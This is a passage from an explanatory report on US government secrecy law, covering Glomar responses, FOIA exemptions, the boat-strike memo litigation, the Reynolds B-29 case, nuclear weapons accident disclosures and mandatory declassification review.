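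In *Phillippi v. CIA* (1976), the D.C. Circuit accepted that the existence of a record can itself be a secret. But before the CIA could defend its refusal to confirm or deny in private, it had to explain the refusal in a public affidavit, in as much detail as possible, so that Phillippi could challenge it. The government later dropped the refusal, released some documents and withheld others. In 1981 the same court upheld the withholding.

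The president's classification order now expressly allows a Glomar response whenever the existence or nonexistence of the records is itself classified. Judges review the response under the same lenient standard as other Exemption 1 claims, but the requester has even less information for challenging it. The agency supplies no Vaughn index, because an index would reveal whether the records exist. It does not have to separate the secret parts of a record from the rest, or even search its files, so it can win without knowing whether it has the records. The judge sees only the agency's affidavits.

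Agencies justify such refusals mainly by arguing that the pattern in a series of honest answers would reveal secrets. Suppose the NSA told requesters that it had no records on persons A and B, then declined to answer about person C. Anyone could infer that C was a target or was talking to one, and A and B would learn that their communications were safe. To avoid revealing this, the agency has to refuse every time, even when it has no records.

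A refusal to confirm or deny applies the mosaic argument to the existence of records. The Supreme Court had accepted similar reasoning in *CIA v. Sims* (1985), a case about MKULTRA, the CIA's program of research into controlling human behavior. The agency had paid 185 private researchers at 80 or more universities and other institutions, and some of the researchers gave people LSD without their knowledge. Two requesters wanted the names of the researchers and institutions. The Court let the CIA withhold the researchers' names. It also let the agency withhold the institutions' names, which seem harmless, because a foreign intelligence service might use them to identify the researchers.

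The argument is persuasive when requesters could ask the same question about one name after another. It is weaker when someone asks whether a policy exists, since the answer reveals little about any individual target. The group in Millett's case tried to use this difference by arguing that its requests might cover general documents that the agencies could safely acknowledge, such as a hypothetical guide to revealing the names of members of Congress in intelligence reports. Millett replied that the requests covered only 48 named people, and that agencies must read a request as its author wrote it. A separate request for the rules, without names, would have been harder to refuse in this way.

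Official acknowledgment can also defeat a Glomar response. After a botched raid in Yemen in 2017, the White House press secretary described it as an intelligence-gathering operation and said that the CIA director had been at the dinner where the president's advisers discussed it. The CIA still refused to confirm or deny that it had an interest in the raid, and a judge rejected the refusal, according to the ACLU of Tennessee. In October 2020, another court rejected the government's refusal to acknowledge its rules for drone strikes and other killings abroad, in lawsuits that the ACLU and The New York Times had filed almost three years earlier (ACLU, 2020). The Biden administration released a redacted version of the rules in 2021.

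A requester who defeats a Glomar response still faces an ordinary FOIA dispute over the records. In *ACLU v. CIA* (2013), the D.C. Circuit found it implausible for the CIA to deny any interest in drone strikes after the president and senior officials had discussed them in public. The CIA then acknowledged that it had records but claimed exemptions for them. By 2016 the courts had let it withhold nearly all of them.

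### Secrecy rules in other statutes

A secrecy statute qualifies under Exemption 3 only if it leaves the agency no discretion about withholding or specifies what the agency may withhold. If Congress passed it after October 2009, it must also cite the exemption. The judge decides only whether the statute qualifies and whether the record falls within it. The agency does not have to predict any damage to national security, and the 2016 rule on foreseeable harm does not apply. The president's ban on classifying information to hide mistakes does not help the requester either, because it limits classification, not withholding under a statute.

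The CIA won *Sims* under one of these statutes, the National Security Act of 1947, which now requires the director of national intelligence to protect intelligence sources and methods. The Supreme Court counted as a "source" anyone who gives the CIA information it needs for its intelligence work, even if the agency never promised that person secrecy. Courts have read "methods" just as broadly. In 2012 the Second Circuit let the CIA withhold records about waterboarding, although the president had by then banned the practice and called it illegal.

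Section 6 of the National Security Agency Act of 1959 is broader still. Under it, no law requires the NSA to disclose its organisation, its functions, any information about its activities, or the names, titles, salaries or number of its employees, whether or not the information is classified. In *Hayden v. NSA* (1979), the D.C. Circuit held that the agency did not have to show that disclosure would do harm, because Congress had already made that judgment for everything the section covers.

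This protection extends to the NSA's dealings with private companies. In 2010 Google announced that hackers in China had attacked it, and newspapers reported that the company had asked the NSA for help. The privacy group EPIC requested the agency's communications with Google about security, and the NSA gave a Glomar response. EPIC argued that the agency could at least release any unsolicited messages from Google. In *EPIC v. NSA* (2012), the D.C. Circuit disagreed, because acknowledging even those messages could reveal whether the NSA had investigated a particular threat.

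The CIA Information Act of 1984 works at an earlier stage, by exempting the CIA from having to search its operational files. These files document how the agency runs its spies, works with foreign services and collects intelligence by technical means. Congress later gave similar exemptions to the NSA and to the agencies that run spy satellites, analyse their images and handle military intelligence. One important exception requires the CIA to search for records about the subject of an official investigation into illegal or improper intelligence activity, for instance by a congressional intelligence committee or the agency's inspector general. A requester may therefore have to wait for officials to open an investigation before the CIA has to search these files.

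Congress can keep a record outside FOIA by passing a secrecy statute or by retaining control of a document it has shared with an agency. In either case, the record's age may not help the requester. In 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the NSA's refusal to release a nearly six-decade-old report on the *USS Liberty*, a US intelligence ship that Israeli forces attacked in 1967, killing 34 crew members. Congress had kept the report outside FOIA, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Says Congress Kept NSA Report Outside FOIA*.

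### Companies' confidential information

Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and "privileged or confidential" commercial or financial information obtained from outside the government. For decades, courts usually treated information that a company had to submit as confidential only if releasing it would probably cause the company substantial competitive harm or make it harder for the government to get such information in future. Agencies and companies often needed market evidence to prove this.

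The Supreme Court abandoned that test in *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019). A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each store in the country received in food stamp payments. The department lost at trial and decided not to appeal, so a grocers' trade association took over the case. The justices held, six to three, that information is confidential at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has given an assurance of privacy. They did not decide whether the assurance is always necessary. Justice Stephen Breyer dissented in part and would have kept a requirement of genuine harm. He warned that companies could treat almost anything as private, including information about how well a public program works.

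The new test largely depends on how a company treats its own information, which is under the company's control. The foreseeable-harm rule restores some of the old requirement, although judges have disagreed about what kind of harm counts. Exemption 4 also protects only information that comes from outside the government. If a company gives an agency the results of its internal safety tests of an AI model, they could easily qualify. The agency's own tests of the same model are harder to withhold under this exemption, except where they reveal what the company supplied, so an agency that wants to keep its tests secret will usually turn to another exemption.

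### Internal advice and the boat-strike memo

Exemption 5 protects memos within and between agencies that an agency's opponent in a lawsuit could not normally obtain. It brings several legal privileges into FOIA. The deliberative process privilege covers opinions and recommendations that officials give before a decision, and the attorney-client privilege covers confidential legal advice. The presidential communications privilege covers communications in which the president or close advisers work toward presidential decisions. It is the most powerful of these privileges because it can protect a whole document, including the facts in it and parts written after the decision.

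These privileges can keep a record secret even when the agency no longer claims it is classified. The CIA withheld one volume of its own history of the failed 1961 Bay of Pigs invasion on the grounds that it was only a draft. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal in 2014, when the draft was about 30 years old. Two years later Congress barred agencies from using the deliberative process privilege for records created at least 25 years before the request, and the CIA released the volume. Congress did not set the same limit for the other privileges.

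Courts make an exception for working law, meaning the rules and legal positions that an agency applies. In *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck & Co.* (1975), the Supreme Court held that an agency cannot keep these secret by calling them advice. The exception is difficult to apply to the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which writes legal opinions for the rest of the executive branch. In 2014 the D.C. Circuit let the government withhold one of the office's opinions about the FBI's access to phone records. The court reasoned that the office could tell the FBI what was lawful but could not set FBI policy, and that the FBI had not adopted the opinion as its own.

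*ACLU v. DOJ*, a lawsuit in the federal court in Manhattan, concerns a memo from the same office. In July 2025 President Donald Trump directed the Defense Department to use force against foreign criminal groups the government had designated as terrorist organisations. On September 2 the military began attacking boats in the Caribbean that it suspected of carrying drugs, and later extended the campaign to the eastern Pacific. Three days after the first strikes, the Office of Legal Counsel issued a memo on the government's legal authority for them. The ACLU and the Center for Constitutional Rights, another legal advocacy group, requested the memo in October and sued in December. By the end of September 2026 the strikes had killed 234 people, according to the ACLU's *Court Rejects Bulk of Trump Administration's Rationale for Keeping Boat Strikes Memo* (2026).

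Much of the memo's argument had already leaked. The Intercept's *Secret Boat Strike Memo Justifies Killings* (2025) reported that the memo treated the drugs, not the people on board, as the target and promised legal immunity to those who carried out the strikes. Officials had discussed the memo in public, and the administration had let members of Congress and their staff read it.

In its May 2026 brief, the Department of Justice (2026) claimed Exemptions 1 and 3 only for the portions of the memo containing classified facts and intelligence sources and methods, so classification alone could not keep the whole memo secret. It claimed Exemption 5 for the entire document. Kalmbacher (2026) wrote in *Judge rejects Trump admin excuses for withholding OLC memo* that the two sides moved closer together on two of the three exemptions, and that their concessions could in theory have led to a redacted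 release. But the government would not give up its claim to withhold everything under Exemption 5.

The ACLU mainly argued that the Pentagon had adopted the memo as its working law. The government replied that the Office of Legal Counsel only advises and cannot make the president's decisions. In July the ACLU sent the judge new testimony by the acting attorney general, Todd Blanche, about the memo. The Department of Justice (2026) responded that legal advice is one of many inputs into a military decision, and that Blanche had discussed the memo only in answer to a senator's questions.

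On September 30, 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer rejected most of the government's case. He found that the Defense Department had treated the memo as its "effective law and policy" on the strikes, which defeated both the deliberative process and attorney-client privileges. The presidential communications privilege survived, as Engelmayer (2026) explained in *Opinion & Order* that October. It had covered the memo when the office wrote it and might still cover the whole document, but the government could lose it by sharing the memo beyond the president's circle of advisers for purposes other than helping the president decide.

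The Defense Department's general counsel, Earl Matthews, had sworn that the department's copy of the memo had gone only to cleared people with a need to know, whom he described as a limited group of senior officials and military leaders or their lawyers. He said only that access outside the department was "limited and strictly controlled". Engelmayer could not tell from this whether the readers were close enough to the president, or whether commanders had used the memo to run operations. He gave the government 14 days to submit the memo for in camera review, with a sworn list of everyone who had seen it, when, and why.

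The government asked Engelmayer on October 8 to withdraw the order for the list. It argued that sharing the memo inside the executive branch could never waive the privilege, and that making the government reveal who had read it, even privately to a judge, would violate the separation of powers. Engelmayer had asked at a hearing in June whether the government thought this privilege could be waived at all, according to Common Dreams. On October 27 he called both arguments baseless and refused to reconsider. He wrote that he had offered the government "a straightforward path to victory" if its account of its tight control over the memo was true.

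The government filed another declaration and a further brief on November 10, according to the ACLU's *FOIA Case Seeking the Trump Administration’s Legal Justification for Deadly Boat Strikes*. The judge issued an order about the declaration a week later, and the government answered the next day. On November 20 the ACLU argued in a nine-page brief that the latest submissions confirmed that the presidential privilege did not apply (Kalmbacher, 2026, *ACLU says Trump admin 'abrogated' all its own excuses*). By then, more than 13 months after the request, the public still did not have the memo. If the judge rejects the privilege, the government can appeal, and Exemptions 1 and 3 may still justify some redactions.

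Engelmayer's two rulings are in tension in practice. The ACLU had to prove that the Pentagon relied on the memo for it to count as working law, but the government can keep the presidential privilege only by showing that very few people in the Pentagon saw it. An administration could satisfy both conditions by letting a handful of senior officials read the legal reasoning and giving everyone else only the resulting orders. Legal advice would then be hardest for the public to obtain when the fewest people had checked the decision it concerned.

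Secrecy does serve a real interest, because presidents need frank legal advice and lawyers may write more cautiously if they expect it to be published. But the administration does not always treat such advice as too sensitive to publish. According to Just Security, it almost immediately released the same office's memo on the operation to capture Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Under the official-acknowledgment rule, that disclosure does not oblige it to release the boat-strike memo.

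The privilege may also expand. The Office of Legal Counsel has concluded that executive privilege can cover the president's communications with private advisers. *What OLC’s Latest Opinion Means for Congressional Oversight of the Private Sector* (Wright and Ganapathy, 2026) examines how this opinion affects requests from Congress, but an agency could try the same argument against a FOIA request for records of what company executives told the president. The argument might fail because Exemption 5 protects only memos within and between agencies, and courts have been wary of extending it to outsiders who are promoting their own interests.

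### Records outside the statute altogether

FOIA does not cover some records because of who holds them, so the question of exemptions never arises. This is true of records held by the National Security Council, where the president's senior officials coordinate foreign and defense policy. In *Armstrong v. Executive Office of the President* (1996), the D.C. Circuit held that the council is not an agency, because it advises the president and has no substantial authority of its own. The Second Circuit agreed in 2016. By contrast, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy does answer FOIA requests. Outsiders who want papers from a policy review run by the council's staff must seek copies from the departments that took part, and those departments can claim exemptions.

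White House records become open to FOIA requests five years after a president leaves office, under the Presidential Records Act of 1978. The president can extend the wait to 12 years for some categories, including classified information and confidential advice. This access depends on the White House keeping its records. In April 2026 the Freedom of the Press Foundation, a group that defends journalists, sued to make the White House comply with the act. The group won a preliminary injunction in May that requires the government to preserve its records while the case continues, according to the foundation's *Our lawsuits*.

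Congressional documents can remain exempt from FOIA even after an agency receives a copy. The Senate Intelligence Committee sent several agencies its full report, more than 6,700 pages long, on the CIA's detention and interrogation program. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit ruled that the agencies' copies were not agency records because the committee had made clear that it intended to keep control of the report. The public has only the declassified summary, which the committee chose to publish. The public therefore cannot use FOIA to find out what the intelligence committees have learned in secret, even though those committees are the main outside check on classified programs.

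FOIA also does not cover most files held by private contractors. In *Forsham v. Harris* (1980), researchers wanted the raw data behind a federally funded study of diabetes treatments. The government had a right to obtain the data but had never done so, and the Supreme Court held that the data were not agency records. Congress made a narrow exception in 2007 for records that a contractor stores on an agency's behalf. Test logs that a contractor keeps for its own use can stay private, so public access depends partly on which documents the agency asks the contractor to deliver.

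### The Pentagon's 2026 proposal

The Pentagon has asked Congress to let the defense secretary withhold "controlled unclassified information" (CUI) from the public, according to CBS News' *Pentagon proposes new secrecy power to withhold unclassified records from public-access laws* (July 15, 2026). At present, the department cannot refuse a FOIA request just because a record is labelled CUI. Transparency advocates told CBS that the change could significantly reduce the public's ability to scrutinise the largest federal agency.

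If Congress agreed, the new law could serve as a secrecy statute under Exemption 3, leaving requesters much less to contest. A judge would mainly check that the record fell within the law, without asking whether its release would harm anyone. There is some case for more protection, because unclassified details about bases, suppliers and computer networks can help an attacker. But a 2011 law already deals with part of this problem. It lets the Pentagon withhold unclassified information about vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure, a far narrower category than CUI, if a senior official finds in writing that the public interest in disclosure does not outweigh the danger.

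As of the July report, the proposal was only a request to Congress, and the Pentagon cannot give itself this power by changing its own rules. The share of FOIA requests granted across the government had already fallen to a little under half in fiscal year 2025, the lowest since 2010, according to New York Times data cited by Reason.

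## How secrecy has covered accident reports, from United States v. Reynolds to nuclear weapons

People harmed by a government accident can also seek its records by suing for damages and demanding relevant documents from the government. The government can block such demands with the state secrets privilege, its right to keep evidence out of a lawsuit when disclosure would endanger national security. An injured person who loses a dispute over the privilege may lose the whole case, whereas a FOIA requester who loses under Exemption 1 only goes without a document. The Supreme Court set the rules for the privilege in 1953 in United States v. Reynolds, a case about a plane crash.

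### The crash and the widows' lawsuit

On October 6, 1948, a B-29 bomber took off from Robins Air Force Base in Georgia to test secret electronic equipment. RCA was developing a guidance system for pilotless bombers, according to a Los Angeles Times article by Barry Siegel, reposted on an aviation forum in *B-29 Articles in LA Times last week* (John H, 2004). At about 20,000 feet one engine failed, and the pilot tried to shut it down but first pressed the button for a different engine. Fire spread across the left wing, and the plane went into a spin and broke up near Waycross. Nine of the 13 people on board died, including three civilian engineers, Albert Palya, Robert Reynolds and William Brauner.

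Newspapers covered the crash at once and even reported that the plane had been testing secret equipment. The copilot told reporters about the engine fire but said he could not discuss what had caused the explosion.

The engineers' widows sued in 1949 under the Federal Tort Claims Act, which makes the United States liable for negligence much as a private person would be. They asked for the Air Force's accident report and the statements of the three surviving crew members. The government refused. It first argued that airmen would be less candid with crash investigators if their words could end up in court, and did not mention military secrets until later.

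In *Brauner v. United States*, the trial judge, Kirkpatrick (1950), found no such privilege in the law. He also thought the widows needed the documents, because the wreck had destroyed much of the evidence and only the government had investigated the crash. When the widows asked for a detailed description of the engine trouble, the government replied with a single sentence about a drop in pressure.

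Air Force Secretary Thomas Finletter then added a second reason for withholding the documents in a formal claim of privilege. He wrote that the plane had been on a "confidential mission" with confidential equipment, and that disclosing "its mission or information concerning its operation or performance" would be harmful. The Air Force's top lawyer, Reginald Harmon, swore that releasing the documents would seriously hamper national security. He offered to let the widows question the survivors about anything unclassified, at government expense.

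At a hearing in August 1950, Kirkpatrick tested this argument with a hypothetical case in which a mail truck hit a taxi. He asked whether a court would have to accept the attorney general's declaration that handing over evidence would endanger the country's whole military position. The government's lawyer agreed that it would. Kirkpatrick ordered the government to show the documents to him alone. It refused, so he treated its negligence as established and awarded the widows $225,000 in total.

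The Third Circuit appeals court upheld the ruling. In *Reynolds v. United States*, Maris (1951) accepted that military secrets were privileged but held that a judge had to decide whether the documents contained any. The government could still withhold the documents from the judge, but it would then lose on the question of negligence, much as prosecutors must sometimes drop a charge to protect a secret. Maris warned that it was "but a small step" from the privilege the government wanted to hiding records because they were embarrassing.

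### The reasonable-danger test

The Supreme Court reversed the decision by six votes to three. Chief Justice Fred Vinson (1953), in *U.S. v. Reynolds*, set out a procedure that courts still use:

1. Only the government can claim the privilege, and a private party cannot waive it.
2. The head of the department that controls the information must make a formal claim after personally considering it.
3. The judge must decide whether there is a "reasonable danger" that producing the evidence would expose military matters that should stay secret for the sake of national security.
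4. The judge should examine the claim more closely when the other side has a strong need for the evidence. But even the strongest need cannot overcome the privilege once the judge is satisfied that military secrets are at stake.

Under Reynolds, a judge should not insist on seeing the evidence, even in private, if the circumstances alone show a reasonable danger of exposing military secrets. Vinson inferred this danger from the B-29's testing of secret equipment, which a report on its crash could well mention. He also thought the widows should have accepted the offer to question the survivors, since nothing suggested that the equipment had caused the accident.

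This last point also weakens the case for withholding the entire report. If the equipment had nothing to do with the fire, a judge could probably have released the pages about the engine and withheld the rest, as Kirkpatrick's order would have allowed.

Vinson rejected the choice Maris had offered the government. He reasoned that it would be unconscionable for the government to prosecute someone while withholding evidence that might help the defense. In a civil case, however, the government is only a defendant and has agreed to be sued on certain terms. The injured person therefore bears the consequences of the secrecy. After the decision, the widows apparently questioned the survivors, then settled for $170,000, about three quarters of what Kirkpatrick had awarded.

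### What the report contained

Judith Palya Loether was seven weeks old when her father, Albert Palya, died. In February 2000 she searched the internet for "B29 + accident" and found a website selling old Air Force accident reports. The Los Angeles Times' *A Daughter Discovers What Really Happened* recounts that, according to the site, the Air Force had in 1996 opened all its reports through 1955. Inside the Air Force (2003) dated the declassification to 2000 instead. Loether paid $63 for 220 pages and 15 photographs. The Brauner family had already filed two FOIA requests about the crash and received blacked-out documents.

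Loether had hoped to learn about her father's secret work and was disappointed to find almost nothing about it. The investigators had written mostly about the plane. In May 1947 the Air Force had ordered shields installed to stop B-29 engines from overheating and to remove a "definite fire hazard". Nobody had fitted them to this plane, and the investigators concluded that it had not been safe to fly. The crew had also skipped the emergency briefing for the civilians on board.

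During the lawsuit, the widows' lawyer had asked whether the government had prescribed any changes to B-29 engines to prevent overheating or reduce the risk of fire. The government's lawyers answered "No", according to Siegel's article. That answer was false, and the widows' case depended on whether such changes had been prescribed.

### Why the courts would not reopen the case

In 2003 one of the widows and the children of the other two asked the Supreme Court to correct its decision in *Reynolds*, arguing that the Air Force had deceived the Court. The Federation of American Scientists (2003) noted that they took no position on whether the legal principles in the decision were right. The Court turned them down in one sentence, so they filed a new lawsuit in Philadelphia. They sought the $55,000 that the widows had given up in the settlement, plus more than 50 years of interest.

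They lost there too, and the Third Circuit affirmed the dismissal. Aldisert (2005), in *Herring v. United States of America*, held that reopening such an old judgment required an intentional fraud by an officer of the court, directed at the court itself, that deceived it. The evidence had to be "clear, unequivocal and convincing". Because the families were accusing Finletter and Harmon of lying under oath, they also had to show that the sworn statements could not reasonably be read as true.

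The case then depended on what "its" meant in Finletter's claim. The families read "its operation or performance" as referring to the secret equipment, about which the report revealed almost nothing. The government read it as referring to the airplane, about which the report revealed a lot. Aldisert found the government's reading more natural and noted that the widows' own lawyer had read the phrase that way in his Supreme Court brief. The statement could therefore be true, so the fraud claim failed. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in May 2006.

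In Reynolds, Vinson accepted the privilege because the accident report might discuss secret electronics. Half a century later, Aldisert upheld the judgment on the different ground that the claim could also cover the workings of the bomber. The families never got a ruling on whether disclosure would have done any harm.

### Was the Air Force hiding secrets or negligence?

Louis Fisher, a scholar of the separation of powers, argued in testimony for a congressional hearing that the executive branch had misled the courts (Fisher, in *Examining the State Secrets Privilege*). The sequence of events supports him. The government claimed military secrets only after its first argument had failed, and by then its lawyers had given the false answer about engine modifications. Loether said in a 2008 statement posted by the Federation of American Scientists that nobody had stamped the report secret. The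 Air Force's experiments with pilotless planes were not wholly secret either. In January 1947 it had flown reporters over Washington in a remote-controlled aircraft to show off the technology.

The government's defenders can point out that the report named the 3150th Electronics Squadron, described a mission that needed a plane able to drop bombs and fly at 20,000 feet or higher, and detailed the B-29's mechanical problems and the Air Force's remedies. According to *Herring v. United States*, the Justice Department's brief opposing Supreme Court review, the trial judge in that case thought such details could have endangered national security in the wrong hands. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, and the Soviet Union was flying its own copy of the plane, so a fix for engine fires might have been useful to Soviet engineers.

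The same brief weakens this argument. The Justice Department wrote that it knew of no sign that B-29 engine fires had been classified at the time of the lawsuit, and that the widows could have tried to prove their case without the report. If so, most of what the widows wanted to know was not secret, although the technical details of the fix might have been.

The evidence does not settle what Finletter and Harmon knew. They may have assumed that any report on a secret flight was sensitive. It is much clearer that the government failed to comply with its own safety orders and then gave the widows a false answer about those orders. A judge who read the report in 1950 could have blacked out the squadron, the altitude and any sensitive engine details, and still told the widows that the Air Force had considered the plane unsafe. That would have been the right outcome whatever the officials' motives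 were.

### The privilege after Reynolds

The government invoked the privilege only five times between 1953 and 1970, but 50 times between 1970 and 1994, the Los Angeles Times reported. One of the claims covered the purchase, insurance and inspection records of a government mail truck involved in an accident, much like the example Kirkpatrick had made up. By 2006 the government had invoked the privilege more than 60 times, and judges had rejected it in only five cases, according to the Christian Science Monitor.

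The misleading affidavit is only part of the problem. Steven Aftergood, who tracked government secrecy for the Federation of American Scientists, wrote that the state secrets privilege existed long before 1953 and would survive proof that *Reynolds* rested on false premises. He thought the courts' mistake was relying on the government's untested claims (History News Network's *The Los Angeles Times Mistakenly Traces the History of State Secrets*). Fisher disagrees about the history and thinks the older precedents have no bearing on modern cases. But both men's criticism leads to the practical question of whether a judge should look at the evidence.

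The Supreme Court returned to the state secrets privilege in two decisions in March 2022. In *United States v. Zubaydah*, a prisoner at Guantánamo Bay sought testimony from two former CIA contractors about his treatment at a secret prison, for use in a criminal investigation in Poland. The European Court of Human Rights had already found that the CIA held him in Poland, but the CIA still refused to confirm or deny that it had run a prison there. Its director argued that foreign intelligence services would stop trusting an agency that confirmed such arrangements.

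The Court accepted the claim even though the location was widely known. Justice Stephen Breyer reasoned that confirmation by the contractors would amount to confirmation by the CIA, and could do harm that press reports had not. The Court ordered Zubaydah's request dismissed. Justice Elena Kagan agreed that the location was privileged but would have let Zubaydah ask about his treatment without naming the country. Justice Neil Gorsuch dissented, joined by Justice Sonia Sotomayor. He thought judges should not pretend to be ignorant of what everyone knew, and cited the B-29 report as a warning against taking officials at their word.

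In *FBI v. Fazaga*, three Muslim men from Southern California alleged that the FBI had sent an informant into their mosques because of their religion. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets a judge privately review some surveillance material to decide whether the government gathered it lawfully. The men argued that this procedure replaced the state secrets privilege in such cases. The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. Justice Samuel Alito, who had sat on the *Herring* panel as an appeals judge, wrote the opinion. The justices did not decide whether the FBI's evidence was privileged or whether the case had to end. In December 2024 the Ninth Circuit found that the trial court had dismissed the religious discrimination claims too early and sent them back.

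The government still sometimes refuses to let a judge see the information it wants to keep secret. In March 2025 the Trump administration invoked the state secrets privilege to avoid telling a federal judge, even privately, when two deportation flights to El Salvador had taken off and left US airspace. The Supreme Court lifted the judge's underlying order two weeks later for reasons unrelated to the privilege.

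The main safeguard against another *Reynolds* is the Justice Department's own policy. In 2009 Attorney General Eric Holder barred the department from defending a claim of privilege meant to hide lawbreaking or administrative error or to avoid embarrassment. He also required the attorney general's personal approval before the department could defend any claim. The policy resembles the ban on classifying information for the same purposes, but unlike that ban, it gives an injured person nothing to enforce in court.

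The government also won much of the protection for crash investigators that Kirkpatrick had refused it. In *United States v. Weber Aircraft Corp.* (1984), the Supreme Court let the Air Force withhold confidential statements to its safety investigators under FOIA's Exemption 5. The Air Force now typically runs two investigations of a serious crash. One stays confidential so that witnesses will speak freely, and the other produces a report for the public. This is a sensible compromise that an agency could also adopt for AI incidents, but the investigators who produce the public report do not have the confidential statements.

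### Nuclear weapons accidents

The armed forces normally refuse to confirm or deny where nuclear weapons are, but a crash on land can make that impossible. Shortly after midnight on January 24, 1961, a B-52 carrying two hydrogen bombs developed a fuel leak, lost its right wing and broke up near Goldsboro, North Carolina. Three of the eight crew members died. Each bomb was about 250 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. One came down by parachute and landed almost intact. The other hit a muddy field at high speed and broke apart, and the Air Force never recovered a part containing uranium.

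Newspapers reported the crash immediately, along with official assurances that the bombs were unarmed and could not have exploded. The next year, the physicist Ralph Lapp contradicted those assurances in his book *Kill and Overkill*. He wrote that five of the six safety devices on one bomb had failed, but readers had no way to check this.

In 1981 the Pentagon published *Narrative Summaries of Accidents Involving U.S. Nuclear Weapons*, which covers 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. A 1968 list had included only 13. The Goldsboro entry gives the wing failure, the casualties, the condition of both bombs and the missing uranium. It also records that no explosion occurred, but omits how close the first bomb came to exploding, so readers could not tell from it how serious the accident had been.

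That information was in a 1969 memo by Parker Jones, who supervised nuclear weapons safety at Sandia, the laboratory that engineers the non-nuclear parts of US bombs. Jones corrected Lapp's account, finding that the bomb had four safety devices, not six. Three had offered no protection as the plane broke up. A single low-voltage switch had stood "between the United States and a major catastrophe", Jones wrote, and a short circuit could plausibly have bypassed it. He concluded that this type of bomb was not safe enough for B-52s on airborne alert, the practice of keeping armed bombers constantly in the air.

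The journalist Eric Schlosser obtained the memo through FOIA, and The Guardian published it in September 2013, more than 52 years after the crash. The next year the National Security Archive, a research group, published more records about the second bomb. The impact had turned its switch to "armed", but had also damaged the contacts the bomb needed to detonate.

The last switch was also a safety device, and it worked, so Jones's interpretation of the accident is not the only possible one. But a design in which one accident disables three out of four protections has much less margin than the official assurances implied.

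There was also a good reason to keep some of this secret, since a description of how a bomb arms itself could help someone who stole one. Weapon designs are Restricted Data, so the 25-year rule would not have released them. But officials could have admitted that only one safety device had held without publishing a wiring diagram. Bombers kept flying on airborne alert until 1968, and the public had to judge the risk without knowing this. The memo came too late to affect the policy, but investigators had examined the bombs in 1961.

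The official list could also mislead. In December 1965 a jet carrying a hydrogen bomb rolled off the aircraft carrier *USS Ticonderoga* and sank with its pilot. The 1981 list places the accident more than 500 miles from land. In 1989 the researchers William Arkin and Joshua Handler used the ship's logs to show that the accident happened about 80 miles from a Japanese island. The distance mattered politically because Japan did not allow nuclear weapons on its territory and the carrier was heading to a Japanese port.

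| Accident | When the event became public | What stayed hidden | When and how it came out |
|---|---|---|---|
| B-29 near Waycross, 1948 | Immediately, in the press | The ignored fire-safety orders | 2000, after the Air Force opened old reports and a private website sold copies |
| B-52 near Goldsboro, 1961 | Immediately, in the press | How close one bomb came to detonating, and why | 1962, in Lapp's partly mistaken account; 2013, in a memo released under FOIA |
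| Jet lost from the *Ticonderoga*, 1965 | By 1981, in the Pentagon's list, which also gave the cause | How close the bomb was to Japan | 1989, from the ship's logs |

Schlosser's requests also showed that the number of nuclear accidents depends on how "accident" is defined. According to The Guardian, the records he obtained covered at least 700 "significant" accidents and incidents involving 1,250 nuclear weapons between 1950 and 1968. Many of these were far less serious than Goldsboro, so they do not prove that the Pentagon left hundreds of disasters off its list. But minor failures are often the best warning of a major one, and the public cannot see them accumulate from a list of only the worst cases.

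## Mandatory declassification review and the interagency appeals panel

The Goldsboro memo reached the public through a FOIA request. Someone who knows a particular classified document exists can instead request a mandatory declassification review (MDR) and make a final appeal to the Interagency Security Classification Appeals Panel (ISCAP). The panel has sided with requesters far more often than judges have, but it decides so few cases that an appeal can take a decade.

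### What a requester can ask for

Under the White House order, a request can seek a document of any age but must describe it well enough for staff to find it with reasonable effort. ISOO's *Seeking Access to Classified Records* (2021) advises requesters to give the author, type of document, date and subject, and notes that a citation or news article often supplies these details. For example, a historian could base a request on a book's footnote citing a Secret Air Force memo of March 3, 1986, about the crash of an experimental aircraft.

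A mandatory declassification review (MDR) request for everything the Air Force has on crashes of experimental aircraft would probably fail. Agencies may refuse requests for broad types of information or whole series of files, according to *Mandatory review for declassification*, a page of the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations. A narrow set of documents can qualify. *Another Way*, a chapter of the National Security Archive's guide for requesters, gives the example of one embassy's classified cables on a single topic over a limited period. Agency staff will not do research for the requester, and they need not release any unclassified records they find. This makes MDR a poor way to discover a secret program, because requesters must already know about the document they want.

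Some classified material is off limits however precise the request:

- information that the agency has reviewed for declassification in the past two years, though it must tell the requester what it decided and how to appeal
- information at issue in a pending lawsuit
- operational files that Congress has exempted from FOIA searches, such as the CIA's
- information from the sitting president and vice president, their staffs, commissions the president has appointed, and White House offices that only advise the president
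- documents that an author must submit for review before publication under a nondisclosure agreement
- nuclear weapons information classified under the Atomic Energy Act

Intelligence agencies may also refuse a request from anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident, which can exclude far more people than FOIA's bar on requests from foreign governments.

The exclusion for White House papers keeps requesters from getting a president's own records while those records matter most politically, but requesters can still ask for what a department wrote itself. Once a president leaves office, the National Archives can review the papers, and requesters can appeal its decisions to ISCAP. Requesters use MDR for the papers of presidents before Ronald Reagan, since FOIA does not cover them.

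### The agency's review and the internal appeal

The Air Force must decide within one year of receiving the historian's request. If another agency holds the memo, that agency must send the request and the memo to the Air Force and pass the answer on to the historian. Reviewers check line by line whether the text still meets the standards for classification, and they must give a reason for every redaction. They can declassify a passage and still withhold it if a statute protects it. They can also refuse to confirm or deny that the memo exists, which is known as a Glomar response.

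In fiscal year 2003, agencies fully declassified about 71% of the pages they reviewed at this stage of mandatory declassification review and partly declassified another 26%. These figures are more than two decades old and cover only requests that agencies answered.

If the Air Force refuses to release any part of the memo, the historian has 60 days to appeal within the agency. The official handling the appeal should normally decide within 60 working days but can take longer. After 180 days without a final decision, the historian may go to ISCAP. If the Air Force does not answer the original request within a year, the historian can go to ISCAP without an internal appeal. LLRX, an online legal research journal, reported in 2024 that agencies rarely answer within the year, so most requesters could skip the internal appeal.

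If an agency does not respond by its deadline, the requester has 60 days to appeal to the panel, under eCFR's *Appeals of agency decisions denying declassification under mandatory review provisions*. According to *Another Way*, a requester who misses this window must wait for the agency to finish its review. Agencies face no comparable penalty for missing their own deadlines.

### Who sits on the panel and how it votes

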